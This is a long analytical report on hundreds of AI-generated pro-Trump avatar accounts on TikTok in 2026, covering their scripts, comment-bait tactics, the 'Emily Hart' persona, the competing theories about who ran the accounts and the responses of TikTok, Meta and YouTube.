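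| "I bet I can get a Trump supporter from every state to comment" | A Black woman in military uniform, a Black man in a work uniform and an older Black woman | The opening complaint that the left calls Republicans disunited |
| "If this offends — you good — keep scrolling" | Women in military fatigues, on ten accounts in one week | The odd pauses and a request to "hit — follow" |

The racetrack and fatigues videos come from Hsu's article. The Rickey Smiley Morning Show described the three people who issued the challenge but did not name their accounts, so those accounts may not all be among the 304.

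The speakers in each template had something in common. The women who had "just made a friend" were all with friends at a sports venue, and the women who told offended viewers to keep scrolling all wore fatigues. The challenge, a script about Republican unity, came from three Black people of different ages and occupations. The operator may have chosen them to suggest that the party was broader than its critics think, or may just have had three Black avatars available.

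Recombining parts saves work, since an operator with ten scripts, ten faces and five settings can make 500 different videos. It may also help the videos reach more people. TikTok's *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* describes a "similarity check" that compares consecutive videos in a user's feed and replaces some if they are too alike, for example because they use the same sound. The check would therefore replace some copies of the same clip if they appeared in a row, but it might allow videos of different women at different venues. TikTok does not specify whether the check also compares what people say.

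Other operators reused the same clip with different text. In April 2026 the writer Dan Tynan spent an evening searching conservative TikTok for AI-generated women, after the designer Bart Fish had posted about them on LinkedIn. The clips he described in Tynan Files' *Attack of the AI Bimbots* lasted about three seconds. A woman, usually blonde and usually in a car, looked at the camera and then looked away, tilted her head or half smiled, without speaking. A country or heavy metal song played, and the message appeared as text over the picture. A silent avatar can't have the wrong accent or pause in the wrong place, but Tynan still found spelling mistakes in the text.

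Tynan's post is hostile and very sarcastic, and he didn't count the accounts or compare them with the Times's. He believed one person ran them all because each had fewer than 20 clips and they seemed to have started at about the same time. That is only a guess, but his description of the format is useful because the Times focused on talking avatars.

### Personas and subjects

Many of the avatars wore military uniform or dressed as immigration agents, "as if trying to capitalize on recent conflicts", in Hsu's words. The United States was at war with Iran, and by late January federal agents had shot dead Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse, in Minneapolis. According to The Daily Beast's *Newsom Mocks Trump, 79, Over Utterly Deranged Posting Spree*, Trump reposted a commentator's baseless claim that Pretti was a terrorist. An avatar dressed as an agent could signal a side in that dispute through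 its uniform alone.

The recurring farm woman, wheelchair user and Black woman in a MAGA hat had no obvious connection with the news. The accounts Tynan found had names like Elizabeth May and Kaylen Rae. They claimed to be from states such as Oklahoma, Florida and Georgia, all of which voted for Trump in 2024, and he saw none from California or New York. Only one had a Black avatar, and her subjects were Barack Obama and the rapper Diddy. He also found one avatar with progressive views. He was almost certain that somebody had made her to outrage conservatives, but he didn't explain why he thought so.

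The accounts posted mostly about national news and celebrities. Hsu listed the war in Iran, abortion and Bad Bunny as subjects, and Tynan added transgender people, the actress Sydney Sweeney and how rude liberals were being in the comments. Some of the accounts that looked like romance scams or sold products filled out their feeds with AI-generated posts on entertainment, sport and religion.

Neither writer mentions a script that named a candidate for Congress or told viewers when to vote, though they quote only a few scripts and others may have. A video about Iran or Bad Bunny can interest viewers across the country, while one about a House race in Ohio would interest few people outside the state. An operator who wanted as many comments as possible would therefore avoid local races, and so might a propagandist who only wanted viewers to feel warmer towards Trump.

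### The account whose avatar changed six times

The account whose avatar changed from brunette to blonde posted about one video every two days. If the avatar's six changes were evenly spaced over the 37 videos, each version appeared in about five videos.

Schiff attributed the changing faces to deliberate targeting of audiences. Tynan, who saw faces change from clip to clip on the accounts he found, blamed the software's poor memory, which he compared to a drunken goldfish's.

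A video generator asked twice for a pretty brunette in a car will probably produce two different women. Users can usually prevent this by giving the generator a picture of the character each time, and the operator of the "Jessica Foster" account had kept one face recognisable for months. A changing face therefore more likely resulted from a cheap tool or a careless operator than from a general limit of the technology.

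Drift explains a slightly different nose better than it explains blonde hair, though. Hair colour is one of the first things people put in a description, and generators usually follow it. Drift should also affect nearly every clip, not six in 37, unless the Times counted only the obvious changes.

Schiff's explanation is hard to support because Hsu's article doesn't connect any version of the woman with an audience. There might have been a connection if, for example, the blonde version had claimed to be from a different state or had talked about different subjects. Targeting several audiences from a single account is also awkward, since its followers can see all the versions and may notice that the woman's eyes have changed to blue. This matters less on TikTok than elsewhere, because the For You page shows individual videos to people who have never visited the account.

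An operator could also have changed the woman on purpose without targeting a particular audience. AI Forensics found that people who run AI accounts try many variations to see which ones TikTok's system promotes. Such an operator would change the avatar's hair, check the views and keep whatever did best. Many of the successful avatars were blonde, so the result would probably be a blonde, and this avatar did turn blonde.

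Trial and error or carelessness seems more likely than targeting. The view counts for the 37 videos, in order of posting, would help distinguish between the first two, but Hsu did not report them. If the operator was experimenting, the changes should mostly follow videos that did badly, whereas careless changes would be unrelated to view counts.

### The avatar that Trump reposted

The platinum-blonde avatar whose content Trump reposted lost her foreign accent within a day of her first posts on 15 January. By April her account had more than 51,000 followers, the highest figure Hsu gave for any of the TikTok accounts. If it started from zero in January, it gained about 550 followers a day on average. Growth may have been much more uneven, because Trump's repost, which Hsu did not date, could have brought in thousands of people at once.

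An avatar's voice is set separately from her face, so it is easy to fix. The quick change suggests that somebody listened to the first two videos and cared whether she sounded American. It is weak evidence of where that person was, because a foreign operator might have begun by copying their own voice, but an American could also have picked the wrong voice from a menu.

Hsu wrote that the avatar made unfounded claims about California's governor, Gavin Newsom, but did not describe the reposted video. A likely candidate is an AI-generated video that Trump shared on his own network, Truth Social, on a Wednesday night in late January. The Daily Beast reported that it showed a fake blonde newscaster claiming Newsom was being "pushed to resign" over a supposed scheme involving his office, Mexican cartels and drug money laundering.

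The two descriptions match quite well. Both women were blonde and AI-generated, both made false or unfounded claims about Newsom, and the date falls about two weeks after the TikTok avatar's first posts. But The Daily Beast did not name the newscaster's account, and Hsu did not call the TikTok avatar a newscaster.

Newsom's office counted 56 posts by Trump in one hour that night, and TheWrap's *Gavin Newsom Fact-Checks Trump's Latest Truth Social Tirade* gives the same figure. They included an AI-generated news clip about Walmart closing most of its Californian stores. In *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, Tani (2026) traced two clips about Walmart that Trump posted in January to a YouTube channel, @MeganWright62. AI-generated attacks on California were therefore reaching Trump from YouTube too, and the newscaster could have come from there.

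She may well be the avatar in Hsu's article, but no published evidence shows that she is. A username or TikTok watermark on the clip could settle the question.

### How comment bait works

Comment bait is a request or challenge designed to make viewers comment, which can help a post spread. It works especially well when the answer is easy. For example, Katie from Iowa, the invented persona from earlier, might ask viewers to comment with the name of their state.

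A man in Ohio who sees the video on his For You page may not follow Katie, but he can name his state in two seconds. Because Katie has just praised Trump, typing "Ohio" also means something like "there are Trump supporters in Ohio too". It lets him declare his side in front of people who will mostly agree with him. If he had to explain his views on Iran, he would probably scroll on.

TikTok's software treats his comment as a sign of interest. The *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* describes how the system uses such signs. It first selects a large number of videos that have passed moderation. It then estimates how likely a user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each one, follow its creator or take other actions. It combines these estimates into a score, and the highest-scoring videos go into the user's feed, subject to the similarity check and some further rules.

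TikTok does not publish the formula, but an invented one shows why a question can make a difference. Suppose the score is the chance that a viewer finishes the video plus five times the chance that the viewer comments:

score = P(finish) + 5 × P(comment)

Without the question, 60% of viewers finish Katie's video and 1% comment, so it scores 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. With the question, 60% still finish it but 4% comment, which raises the score to 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. If the videos competing for the same place in the feed score about 0.70, Katie's video wins the place only with the question. The real effect could be larger or smaller. Commenting may also increase the time people spend on the video, which TikTok also counts, because a short clip can play several times while someone types.

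The system then selects more viewers. TikTok gives the example of two users who have interacted with the same two videos. If one also interacts with a third, the system may predict that the other will too. The man in Ohio has probably watched other pro-Trump videos, so his comment makes it more likely that people with similar habits will see Katie, whether or not the system interprets the word "Ohio". Some of them will name their own states, and a few will follow her.

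Whether the comments are friendly may not matter much either. TikTok's lists of signals include commenting and make no exception for comments such as "this is AI". A viewer who comments to expose Katie could therefore help her reach more people, although marking the video "Not Interested" should have the opposite effect.

TikTok wrote these explanations before the new American company took over, but comments still counted in the spring of 2026. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the new company filed with the state's attorney general on 1 April, contains the guidelines then in force. According to these guidelines, the For You system considers what users like, share, comment on and search for, as well as what is trending. They give no weights, so they don't show whether a comment counted more or less than before.

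TikTok also tries to limit the tactic. Its algorithm gives a lower score to videos that look like engagement bait, according to an explanation in Fortune (2025). Under the guidelines in the California filing, posts that trick people into engaging are not eligible for the For You feed. Examples include "like-for-like" promises, false incentives to follow and misleading claims meant to boost views. A plain question about where viewers live is not obviously a trick, and plenty of real people ask it, so operators have a reason to prefer small talk to cruder requests. Some of the avatar videos passed 500,000 views, so TikTok didn't hold all of them back.

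### What the accounts asked viewers to do

The simplest request was for viewers to name their state. Tynan saw hundreds of people do so under the videos he found, while some men tried to flirt with the avatar instead. From these public answers, the operator could learn roughly where sympathetic viewers lived. A romance scammer could use that information to start a conversation, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

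The bet about getting a Trump supporter from every state to comment added an opponent, so viewers who said where they lived were also proving the left wrong. It also turned the comments into a collective task that needed at least fifty people. A viewer from Wyoming had a particular reason to comment if nobody else had named the state, but could still comment if someone had. At least 13 accounts shared a biography that asked Trump supporters to "let me know", which was a vaguer version of the same invitation.

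Other requests were for followers. The women in fatigues told offended viewers to keep scrolling and asked the rest to follow. The offended viewers were unlikely to follow a pro-Trump soldier anyway, and for everyone else, following became a small act of defiance. Some of the offended presumably stayed to argue, which would have added comments.

A few accounts seem to have promoted livestreams. Hsu quoted the request "follow me first if like my live", and Live is TikTok's livestreaming feature. Given the English on these accounts, "live" could also be a mistake for "life". Hsu did not report anyone seeing one of the avatars in a livestream.

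### What followers unlocked

Followers mattered not just for popularity but also because TikTok withholds some features from small accounts. To broadcast live, an account's owner must be at least 18 and, in most regions, have at least 1,000 followers, according to *TikTok*, a guide that Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, updated on 12 November 2026. The minimum varies, and TikTok announced in *Helping creators build thriving LIVE communities* (2024) that it was testing different ones.

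During a livestream, viewers can send virtual gifts bought with real money. TikTok converts the gifts into "diamonds", which the creator may be able to exchange for a reward. These rewards would explain why a new account might ask for followers first, although an account using an AI avatar would have had difficulty keeping the money. Under the 2024 rules, inauthentic or low-quality livestreams could not earn money, and the guidelines in the California filing allow TikTok to restrict streamers who pretend to be someone else.

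TikTok's direct payments have a higher threshold of 10,000 followers, along with requirements for views and video length. According to TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024), the program calculates rewards from originality, viewing time, search value and audience engagement, which includes likes, comments and shares. A question that draws comments could therefore bring a video more viewers and also increase its maker's earnings.

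The avatar accounts with more than 35,000 followers had easily passed both follower thresholds, and a single video with 500,000 views would have met the viewing requirement. But the three-second clips that Tynan saw were far shorter than the one-minute minimum, so they couldn't qualify no matter how many people named their state in the comments. The clips could still build an account's following for some other use.

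### Bots among the commenters

Hsu noted that bot activity might have inflated the accounts' engagement. Tynan thought it quite likely that many of the commenters were fake. He described how an operator could create a large set of accounts, use some to post the videos and use the rest to comment on them, but he did not test whether the accounts he found worked this way.

Fake comments would be most useful soon after a video is posted. A video that asks viewers to name their state looks unpopular if nobody has answered, and a viewer in Ohio is more likely to join in if people have already named Texas, Alabama and Florida. A few early comments might also lead TikTok's system to show the video to more people. But the operator would be taking a risk, because TikTok's guidelines ban using bots to write comments, and the company looks for accounts that behave like bots and removes engagement it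 considers fake.

One-word answers make bots hard to spot, because "Texas" looks the same whether a bot or a person wrote it. The commenting accounts would be more informative. If the same few hundred accounts had answered on dozens of avatar videos, or had all been created in the same week, they would probably be fake. Neither Hsu nor Tynan reported checking this, so the number of comments under a video is not a reliable count of the people who answered.

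The researchers Hsu consulted thought the comments suggested that many users believed the avatars were real. A compliment or question addressed to the woman in the video is reasonable evidence of that, if a person wrote it. The name of a state is much weaker evidence, because someone can comment "Ohio" to get the state on the list without thinking about who is asking.

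## Who runs the accounts: the evidence published in April 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly identified an operator of any of the 304 accounts. Experts told Hsu in April that it was difficult to determine whether the accounts came from a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation, an experiment or something else. AFP's *Fervent and fake* (2026) reported that it was still unclear in May who was behind such avatars.

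The main possibilities are independent spammers, a content or marketing firm working for a client, a foreign influence operation and a domestic political campaign. These can overlap, since a spammer may live abroad and a firm may work for a campaign or a government. Different clusters may have had different operators, so an explanation that fits the romance scams may not fit the accounts showing women in fatigues.

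### TikTok's finding

TikTok told Hsu that it had carefully reviewed the 304 accounts and found "zero indication of covert influence operations." It concluded that they belonged to spammers trying to mine engagement and was already removing the accounts.

TikTok had access to login, device and payment records that outsiders lacked. If, for example, one phone outside the United States had logged in to eighty accounts supposedly based in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, TikTok could discover this quickly, while an outsider comparing captions might never discover it.

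However, the statement that Hsu quoted included no such records. Hsu did not report how many operators TikTok had found, where they had logged in from, whether the accounts shared devices or whether any of them had earned money on the app. AFP reported none of this in May either, so outsiders have to take the finding on trust.

TikTok also had a stake in the answer. A foreign government using the app to praise the president would have been much more embarrassing than spam, especially three months after a new American company took over. That is a good reason to want to see the evidence, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

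Even a thorough and honest review could miss a political consultant who hired a firm to make the videos and paid it by bank transfer, because the payment would not appear in TikTok's records. TikTok would see a business using many phones to post videos that attract comments, which looks like spam. The finding is probably better evidence against a foreign government's operation, whose devices or connections TikTok might recognise from earlier cases, than against a paid domestic political operation.

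### The researchers' emphasis on persuasion

The researchers Hsu consulted put more weight on what the avatars were telling people. They thought the accounts suggested a sweeping effort to hook conservative voters. Yoon of CivAI inferred from the large number of videos that the people behind the accounts were trying to spread political messages and "give an illusion of a consensus." Another expert, whom Hsu did not name, described the approach as "spray mode" rather than precision.

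The number of videos doesn't distinguish persuasion from spam. Someone who wants to fake a majority needs a lot of videos, but so does someone who wants money and knows most videos will fail. The accounts AI Forensics studied in 2025 followed the second pattern.

The researchers were also less united against TikTok's view than the April article might suggest. In May, Daniel Schiff, who co-directs GRAIL with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, told AFP that many AI influencers had commercial goals and were "using politics as a means rather than an end." He expected more AI-generated political messaging as the election approached, with influencers created mainly for profit. His description is close to TikTok's, though he was talking about AI influencers in general, and his lab had found only a dozen of the accounts in the Times investigation.

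Yoon and TikTok could both be right. If hundreds of spammers independently discover that praising Trump attracts comments, viewers may get the false impression that a majority supports him, even though none of the spammers intended it. Yoon would then be right about the effect but wrong about the purpose.

### What poor English does and doesn't show

The accounts' English is the main reason to suspect foreign operators. Native speakers also misspell words like "president", but they rarely write "sharing you the truth" instead of "sharing the truth with you". A learner may assume that "share" works like "give". The request to "follow me first if like my live" leaves out "you", another kind of mistake common among learners and in poor translations.

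Such mistakes make a foreign operator more likely but don't prove one. Many Americans learned English as a second language, and an American could also have copied or bought text written by a foreigner. Text can be copied many times, so the 13 accounts with the same garbled biography are evidence about only one writer. The brief foreign accent of the avatar that Trump reposted is also weak evidence.

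Good English doesn't prove that an operator is American either, since anyone can ask a chatbot to write or correct a caption. The mistakes are therefore slightly surprising, because operators who could generate a convincing woman apparently didn't ask a chatbot to check one sentence. That suggests haste or indifference, which fits somebody running many cheap accounts better than a careful, well-funded organisation.

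A foreign operator also doesn't have to be working for a state. Americans are an attractive audience for anyone who wants to make money, and even a small income can be worthwhile in a country where wages are lower. The people behind the Sri Lankan Facebook pages that ISD investigated seem to have posted about British immigration only for money. The creator of "Emily Hart" has explained this reasoning himself.

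### "Emily Hart", a persona made for money

Emily Hart was an AI-generated Instagram persona, a blonde nurse who liked beer, rifles and ice fishing. On 21 April 2026, four days after the Times published its investigation online, WIRED ran an article by Ej Dickson about the man who created her. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) summarises Dickson's findings. The creator tells much of the story himself in *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, a podcast episode from KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster.

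The man, who uses the pseudonym Sam, was 22 and in his final year of medical school in northern India. He told KQED that the part-time jobs open to students there paid about a dollar an hour. He had already tried selling study notes and making AI-generated Roblox videos for YouTube. Then he came across an AI-generated "blonde military girl" on Instagram who posed with Trump and had a huge following. He didn't name her, but the description fits Jessica Foster.

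Before turning to American politics, Sam tried to make an Indian version of the soldier, but Google's image generator gave him women who looked fake, and he realised that Indian men would not spend as much as Americans. He was particularly impressed by tipping, which he had never seen anyone do in India. So he made an American woman and launched her in January 2026 as a fairly generic nurse from Buffalo.

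Sam's choice of politics came from his audience and from Gemini, Google's chatbot. He said that his first few messages came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies. ThePrint quotes a transcript that he gave to WIRED, in which Gemini suggested a "MAGA/conservative niche" and called it a "cheat code". It said that older conservative men in the US often had more disposable income and were more loyal. A Gemini spokesperson said that the chatbot is designed to give neutral responses that do not favour any ideology. That statement is compatible with the transcript, since advice on which customers have money need not favour their opinions.

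Sam then studied how Trump supporters talked online and wrote captions he didn't believe, opposing abortion, immigration and gun control. He told KQED that the more divisive captions got more engagement. Criticism from angry liberals also made the posts more visible. The generator made mistakes with Emily's hair and eyes, so he covered them with a MAGA cap and sunglasses, even indoors and at night.

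One recurring character among the 304 accounts was a Black woman in a red MAGA hat and aviator sunglasses. That combination is too obvious to connect her with Sam, but the hat may be there to hide bad hair as well as to make a political point.

Sam also used a trick unrelated to politics, putting a picture of Emily in a swimsuit into a short video for a fraction of a second, so men replayed it several times trying to pause at the right moment. Instagram counted the replays as a sign of interest. Sam said that videos that would normally have had 200 or 300 views got between 10,000 and 50,000 this way.

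Sam made his money outside Instagram. Subscribers paid on Fanvue to see explicit pictures that he had made with xAI's Grok, and some tipped $10 or $20 to get a reply to a message. He also sold T-shirts, including one that read "PTSD: Pretty Tired of Stupid Democrats". ThePrint puts his income at a few thousand dollars a month. Mediaite's *Indian Man Made Enough Money for Med School After Tricking Dumb Republicans* quotes him as saying the work took 30 to 50 minutes a day. The headline exaggerates a little, because his parents were helping with his tuition. He told KQED that he wanted the money for travel, protein powder and a possible move to the United States.

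Most of these figures come from Sam. He told KQED that the account gained its first thousand followers in three weeks and about 14,000 in the following week, along with 20 million views. He told WIRED that every video was getting between 3 and 10 million views. These figures can't both describe the whole life of the account, and there are no published payment records to check his income against. The advice from Gemini is better documented than the earnings because of the transcript.

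Sam's liberal version of Emily is weak evidence about the two parties' supporters. She had dyed red hair, a nose ring and a coffee cup, and was set in Bushwick, a fashionable part of Brooklyn. Dickson told KQED that the liberal version was very generic and clearly less developed than Emily. Sam had also made Emily after watching a pro-Trump soldier succeed, and he doesn't mention a liberal example he could have copied in the same way.

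The case matters more as evidence about motives. Emily's operator disliked Trump, thought Trump's supporters were stupid and wanted their money. Yet someone who saw only her captions about abortion and deportation could reasonably have concluded that he wanted to change or harden people's politics. Political content can therefore be a completely misleading guide to an operator's purpose, although one student's case doesn't establish how often this happens.

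Location mistakes are also hard to interpret. Sam accidentally set the location on Emily's Facebook profile to New Delhi. An investigator might have identified the country correctly but wrongly suspected a foreign influence operation. A man who wrote to Emily noticed the location, but he only asked whether she had been to India and warned her that it wasn't safe for women.

There is no published evidence that Sam ran any of the 304 TikTok accounts. Instagram removed Emily's account in February for "fraudulent" activity, but the Times was still finding new videos from the TikTok avatars in the spring.

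### Independent spammers

Much of what the accounts did is consistent with spam. They sought followers and comments, and some sold hair-removal cream or tours to China. Their non-political filler would do little for a political cause but could attract more followers. AFP described a TikTok avatar that asked Trump voters to declare themselves in the comments and promised them "a new follower from Texas" in return. Another avatar's Instagram profile led to a site that sold MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500.

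The accounts that looked like romance scams fit this explanation too. Men who subscribed to Emily Hart told her about their loneliness, their marriages and the deaths of relatives, although Sam says he told them that she was artificial. A fraudster who hid that fact could have exploited what they shared. Political agreement could also make a stranger seem more trustworthy, so a scammer has a reason to give an avatar a MAGA hat even if nobody is paying to influence votes.

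Many of the accounts did not visibly sell anything, which fits less well with a profit motive. Hsu described these as apparently intent on manipulating political opinion. They may have been waiting for more followers before selling, since the first visible video on nearly all the accounts was less than a year old. That is plausible but too convenient, because it could explain away any account that never sells anything. A switch to products, paid pictures or livestream gifts over another six months would have supported it, but TikTok was removing the profiles.

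The shared biographies and scripts make it doubtful that the accounts are "independent", but they could come from one spammer with many accounts or from a common supplier. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used synthetic news presenters and AI-written scripts to profit from interest in the war in Ukraine. Accounts that share templates and a political subject could therefore still be spam.

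Payment records would be the best test because they could show whether the accounts earned money from TikTok, advertisers or buyers, and whether it went to one person or many. Messages offering the accounts for sale would also be strong evidence, because a large following has resale value even if the owner never sells any cream.

### A hired content or marketing firm

If a firm ran the accounts, that would explain why the same farm woman and wheelchair user appeared on several of them. A firm would keep a library of characters and scripts and give its staff lists of profiles to fill in. This could also explain the strange mixture of products, since an agency with several clients might well promote both hair-removal cream and tours to China, which a single brand would be unlikely to sell together.

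The videos' poor quality is harder to explain. A client who paid for pro-Trump videos would presumably object to "presidont", unless the client never checked the videos. There might also have been no political client. A firm could use praise of Trump to build up accounts cheaply and then rent them to advertisers, which would make it a spam business. The business that Tani later described shows that a company can make money from formulaic political videos, but nothing connects it with the 304 accounts.

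Firms that could do this work existed. Hsu interviewed Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, an advertising start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Doublespeed runs large numbers of AI-generated influencers from racks of smartphones, or "bot farms". Posting from its own phone presumably makes an account look more like an ordinary user's, and it could make it harder for TikTok to connect accounts with the same owner. Doublespeed claims in its advertising that one person can now do the work of a 30-person creator team for a tenth of the former cost of $40,000.

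Lakhani told The Times that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached Doublespeed, and that it had turned down political campaigns on moral grounds. He said other companies were taking such contracts, which were bigger and "very tempting." If he was right, there was a market for political avatars on both sides in the spring of 2026. But he had an interest in making his company look sought-after and principled, and Hsu did not name the other companies. Hsu also reported no connection between Doublespeed and the pro-Trump accounts.

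#### What the videos might have cost

Lakhani estimated that each post with a pro-Trump avatar probably cost $1 to $3 to generate. Hsu gave the number of videos for only one account, the brunette who turned blonde, which had posted 37 since early February. If all 304 accounts had posted that many, the total would be

304 × 37 = 11,248 videos,

and generating them would have cost about $11,000 to $34,000.

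This is only an illustration, because the other accounts may have posted far more or far less. The accounts Tynan found had fewer than 20 videos each. At 20 videos per account, the total falls to 6,080 videos and about $6,000 to $18,000.

The price is also uncertain. Lakhani sells AI advertising, so he benefits if people think AI videos are cheap, and he was estimating other people's costs. But his figure is close to the 80 cents to $2.50 that Stanusch and colleagues calculated for AI videos on TikTok in 2025. Neither estimate necessarily covers phones, bought followers or the account operators' time.

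The time needed to run the accounts could matter more than the videos. If every account took half an hour a day, the lower end of what Sam spent on Emily Hart, 304 accounts would take 152 hours a day, or 19 people working eight-hour days. Reusing scripts and posting only every other day would reduce this a lot. Still, the labour required is a reason to expect such work to be done where wages are low, whoever commissions it.

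The total is too small to make any of the four explanations implausible. A government or a national campaign could easily pay it, and a small business could afford it. If 304 separate people each ran one account, each would have spent between $37 and $111.

### A foreign influence operation

The odd English, the foreign accent and the invented American homes fit a foreign spammer about as well as a foreign government. The lack of an obvious product on many of the accounts may fit a government better, since a government doesn't need its avatars to earn money. But TikTok said it had looked for covert influence operations and found no sign of one.

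The hair-removal cream, romance scams and China tours make it less likely that a state runs the accounts. An influence operation might sell things to disguise itself or cover its costs, but romance scams would increase the risk that users report its accounts. The China tours are not evidence of a Chinese government operation, since a travel agent has a much simpler reason to advertise them and a reseller could do so from any country.

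Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence campaign, offers a comparison. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, reported at the end of October that Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, had found Spamouflage accounts, likely linked to China, posing as American voters. Four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity were amplifying MAGA-style personas. Darren Linvill of Clemson University called the campaign "famously bad at mimicking real Americans." China's embassy denied that the country interferes in US elections.

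Clumsy English therefore doesn't rule out a state. But the Spamouflage accounts questioned the integrity of elections and the legitimacy of American democracy, while the scripts Hsu quoted praised Trump and asked for comments. The accounts Graphika identified were also on X, and there is no known link between them and the 304. Steel and colleagues later judged that the TikTok and Instagram network was almost certainly run from outside North America, but that isn't evidence about the 304 either.

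An account's purpose can also change when its owner does. Graphika found one with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a blog on Philippine culture but had begun to post pro-China and divisive American material. It couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked the account or the original operator had sold it or lost control of it in some other way. An operator could similarly build up a pro-Trump avatar as spam and later sell it to a government. TikTok's review in April could not have ruled out a later sale, but removing the account would have prevented one.

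Login records could show which country the operators worked from, but not who employed them. To show that a state was involved, investigators would need more specific evidence, such as government payments, leaked instructions, or devices that the same operators had used in an operation already traced to that state.

### A domestic political campaign

The case for an American campaign is mainly that the avatars praised the president and attacked the left in an election year, and that Hsu found no left-leaning equivalent. If Lakhani was right, people in both parties were also trying to buy this kind of service.

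The details fit less well. An American consultant would probably notice that "sharing you the truth" sounds foreign, and a campaign wouldn't normally want its supporters to end up in a romance scam. The quoted scripts also contain no candidates' names, which makes a campaign for a particular seat less likely than a national group that only wanted to make Trump look popular.

Zach Parkinson, the Republican National Committee's communications director, told Hsu that the committee was not involved in the accounts. He said that Republican campaigns should use every tool they could, including AI, but that AI was no "silver bullet" and authenticity still mattered most.

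The denial has some value as evidence, since a former employee or contractor could expose a lie. But Parkinson spoke only for the committee, and he couldn't rule out that a candidate, an outside political group or a consultant had paid for some of the videos without telling him. There is no published evidence that any of them did.

A contract or invoice would settle who runs the accounts. Federal campaigns and political committees have to report their spending, so a payment to an avatar company might appear in a public filing. If a campaign paid a consultant who hired the company, the filing might show only the consultant's name.

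A supporter who enjoys making avatars could also have made the videos without any campaign's knowledge. At Lakhani's prices, 37 videos cost no more than $111, which an individual could afford. Such a person would have no client and might not be trying to make money. This could explain a few of the profiles that sold nothing, but it doesn't explain the clusters with shared characters and biographies well.

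## What TikTok, Meta and YouTube did, and the rules that applied

TikTok could act against the 304 accounts for missing AI labels or deceptive behaviour without knowing who ran them.

### The companies' responses

TikTok made the firmest commitment, telling Hsu that it was removing the accounts. The Star's version quotes TikTok calling such spam "an unfortunate regular occurrence across phones and social media." Nobody appears to have published a count of the accounts it removed.

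Some of the 304 accounts had disappeared before the article came out, but TikTok may not have removed them, since operators can delete or hide their own accounts. The same uncertainty arose in Moldova after police and journalists exposed a network that used AI-generated videos to encourage anti-government protests. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) reports that a number of posts then became unavailable, and that it was unclear whether TikTok or the operators were responsible.

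TikTok's overall figures are too large to show whether it kept its promise. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the American company removed 14.6 million fake accounts between April and June. At that average rate, removing 304 accounts would take less than three minutes.

It is also unclear whether the operators came back. AFP still described pro-Trump avatars on TikTok in May, but these could have been accounts that were never removed, replacements for removed ones, or unrelated accounts. TikTok's rules forbid people it has banned from opening new accounts, and the company says it blocked the creation of 64.8 million spam accounts that spring. An operator who got past those checks could reuse the old scripts and avatars immediately.

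Meta told Hsu that users must disclose photorealistic content made or edited with AI or face penalties, and added that such content can be hard to identify. Hsu did not report any promise by Meta to remove the accounts that GRAIL had found on Instagram and Facebook. Instagram had already removed two similar personas, "Jessica Foster" and "Emily Hart".

YouTube told Hsu that it was reviewing channels with political AI avatars and terminating those that broke its policies on spam and deceptive practices. That wording suggests that a political avatar was not enough on its own to get a channel terminated. Nelson had found nine channels, but Hsu did not report how many of them YouTube terminated.

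ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026) reports that in July TikTok announced plans to test better detection of accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam about politics, money or medicine, which was closer to the problem Hsu had described. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026) notes that TikTok did not explain which accounts would qualify or what would happen to them. Hutchinson's *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (2026) reports that in October the American company also promised more monitoring of influence operations and misleading AI content before the midterms. Neither announcement shows what happened to the accounts from April.

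### TikTok's rules and the racetrack video

The guidelines in TikTok's California filing require creators to label realistic AI-generated people or scenes, using TikTok's own label or a clear caption, sticker or watermark. They also ban several kinds of deception and all paid political advertising.

The video of the blonde at the racetrack, whose caption begins "I'm new here", is a useful test.

| TikTok's rule | What the video shows | What a reviewer would still need to know |
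|---|---|---|
| Label realistic AI-generated people | A realistic woman and no AI label | Whether the footage is in fact AI-generated |
| Don't pose as a fake person in order to mislead | A first-person caption from a woman who doesn't exist | Whether the profile presents her as a fictional character, and what the operator wants from viewers |
| Don't use automation to run many accounts or post repetitive content | A line and caption that also appear in two other videos | Whether one person or program posted all three |
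| Don't secretly coordinate accounts to promote a candidate or political issue | Praise for Trump | Who runs the accounts, and why |
| Don't post paid political advertising | No sign of payment | Whether anybody paid for the video |

If the Times was right that the video is AI-generated, it clearly breaks the labelling rule. It probably breaks the rule on fake people too, because the caption gives no hint that the woman is fictional. TikTok allows people to have several accounts for creative expression, so an operator could claim that she was a character, but that claim would be more convincing if the account had told viewers she was one.

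A reviewer who saw only this video could not tell whether the other three rules had been broken. The shared caption is a good reason to look for more accounts, but a decision on those rules would require the same private records needed for attribution.

TikTok also has an ambiguous rule against AI-generated content that misleads people about matters of public importance. One of its examples is "a political endorsement or condemnation that never happened." TikTok probably meant forged endorsements from real people or organisations, since its other examples include imitation news reports and invented statements by public figures. Taken literally, though, the phrase could cover praise for Trump from a woman who doesn't exist, and even a labelled avatar might break the rule.

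The penalty depends on which rule TikTok applies. If a label is missing, it can remove the post, restrict it or simply add the label, depending on the potential harm. For deceptive account behaviour, it can ban the account and any others the operator opens. TikTok therefore probably removed whole accounts because it had found spam.

TikTok also promises to tell people why it has removed their accounts and to let them appeal. An appeal might restore the account of any real Trump supporter whom the Times included by mistake.

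### Rules at Meta and YouTube

Meta's disclosure rule, as the company described it to Hsu, would cover the racetrack video if someone posted it on Instagram. Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose AI-generated content that viewers could easily mistake for real. Both companies also ban fake engagement and various kinds of deceptive accounts, so their rules broadly resemble TikTok's.

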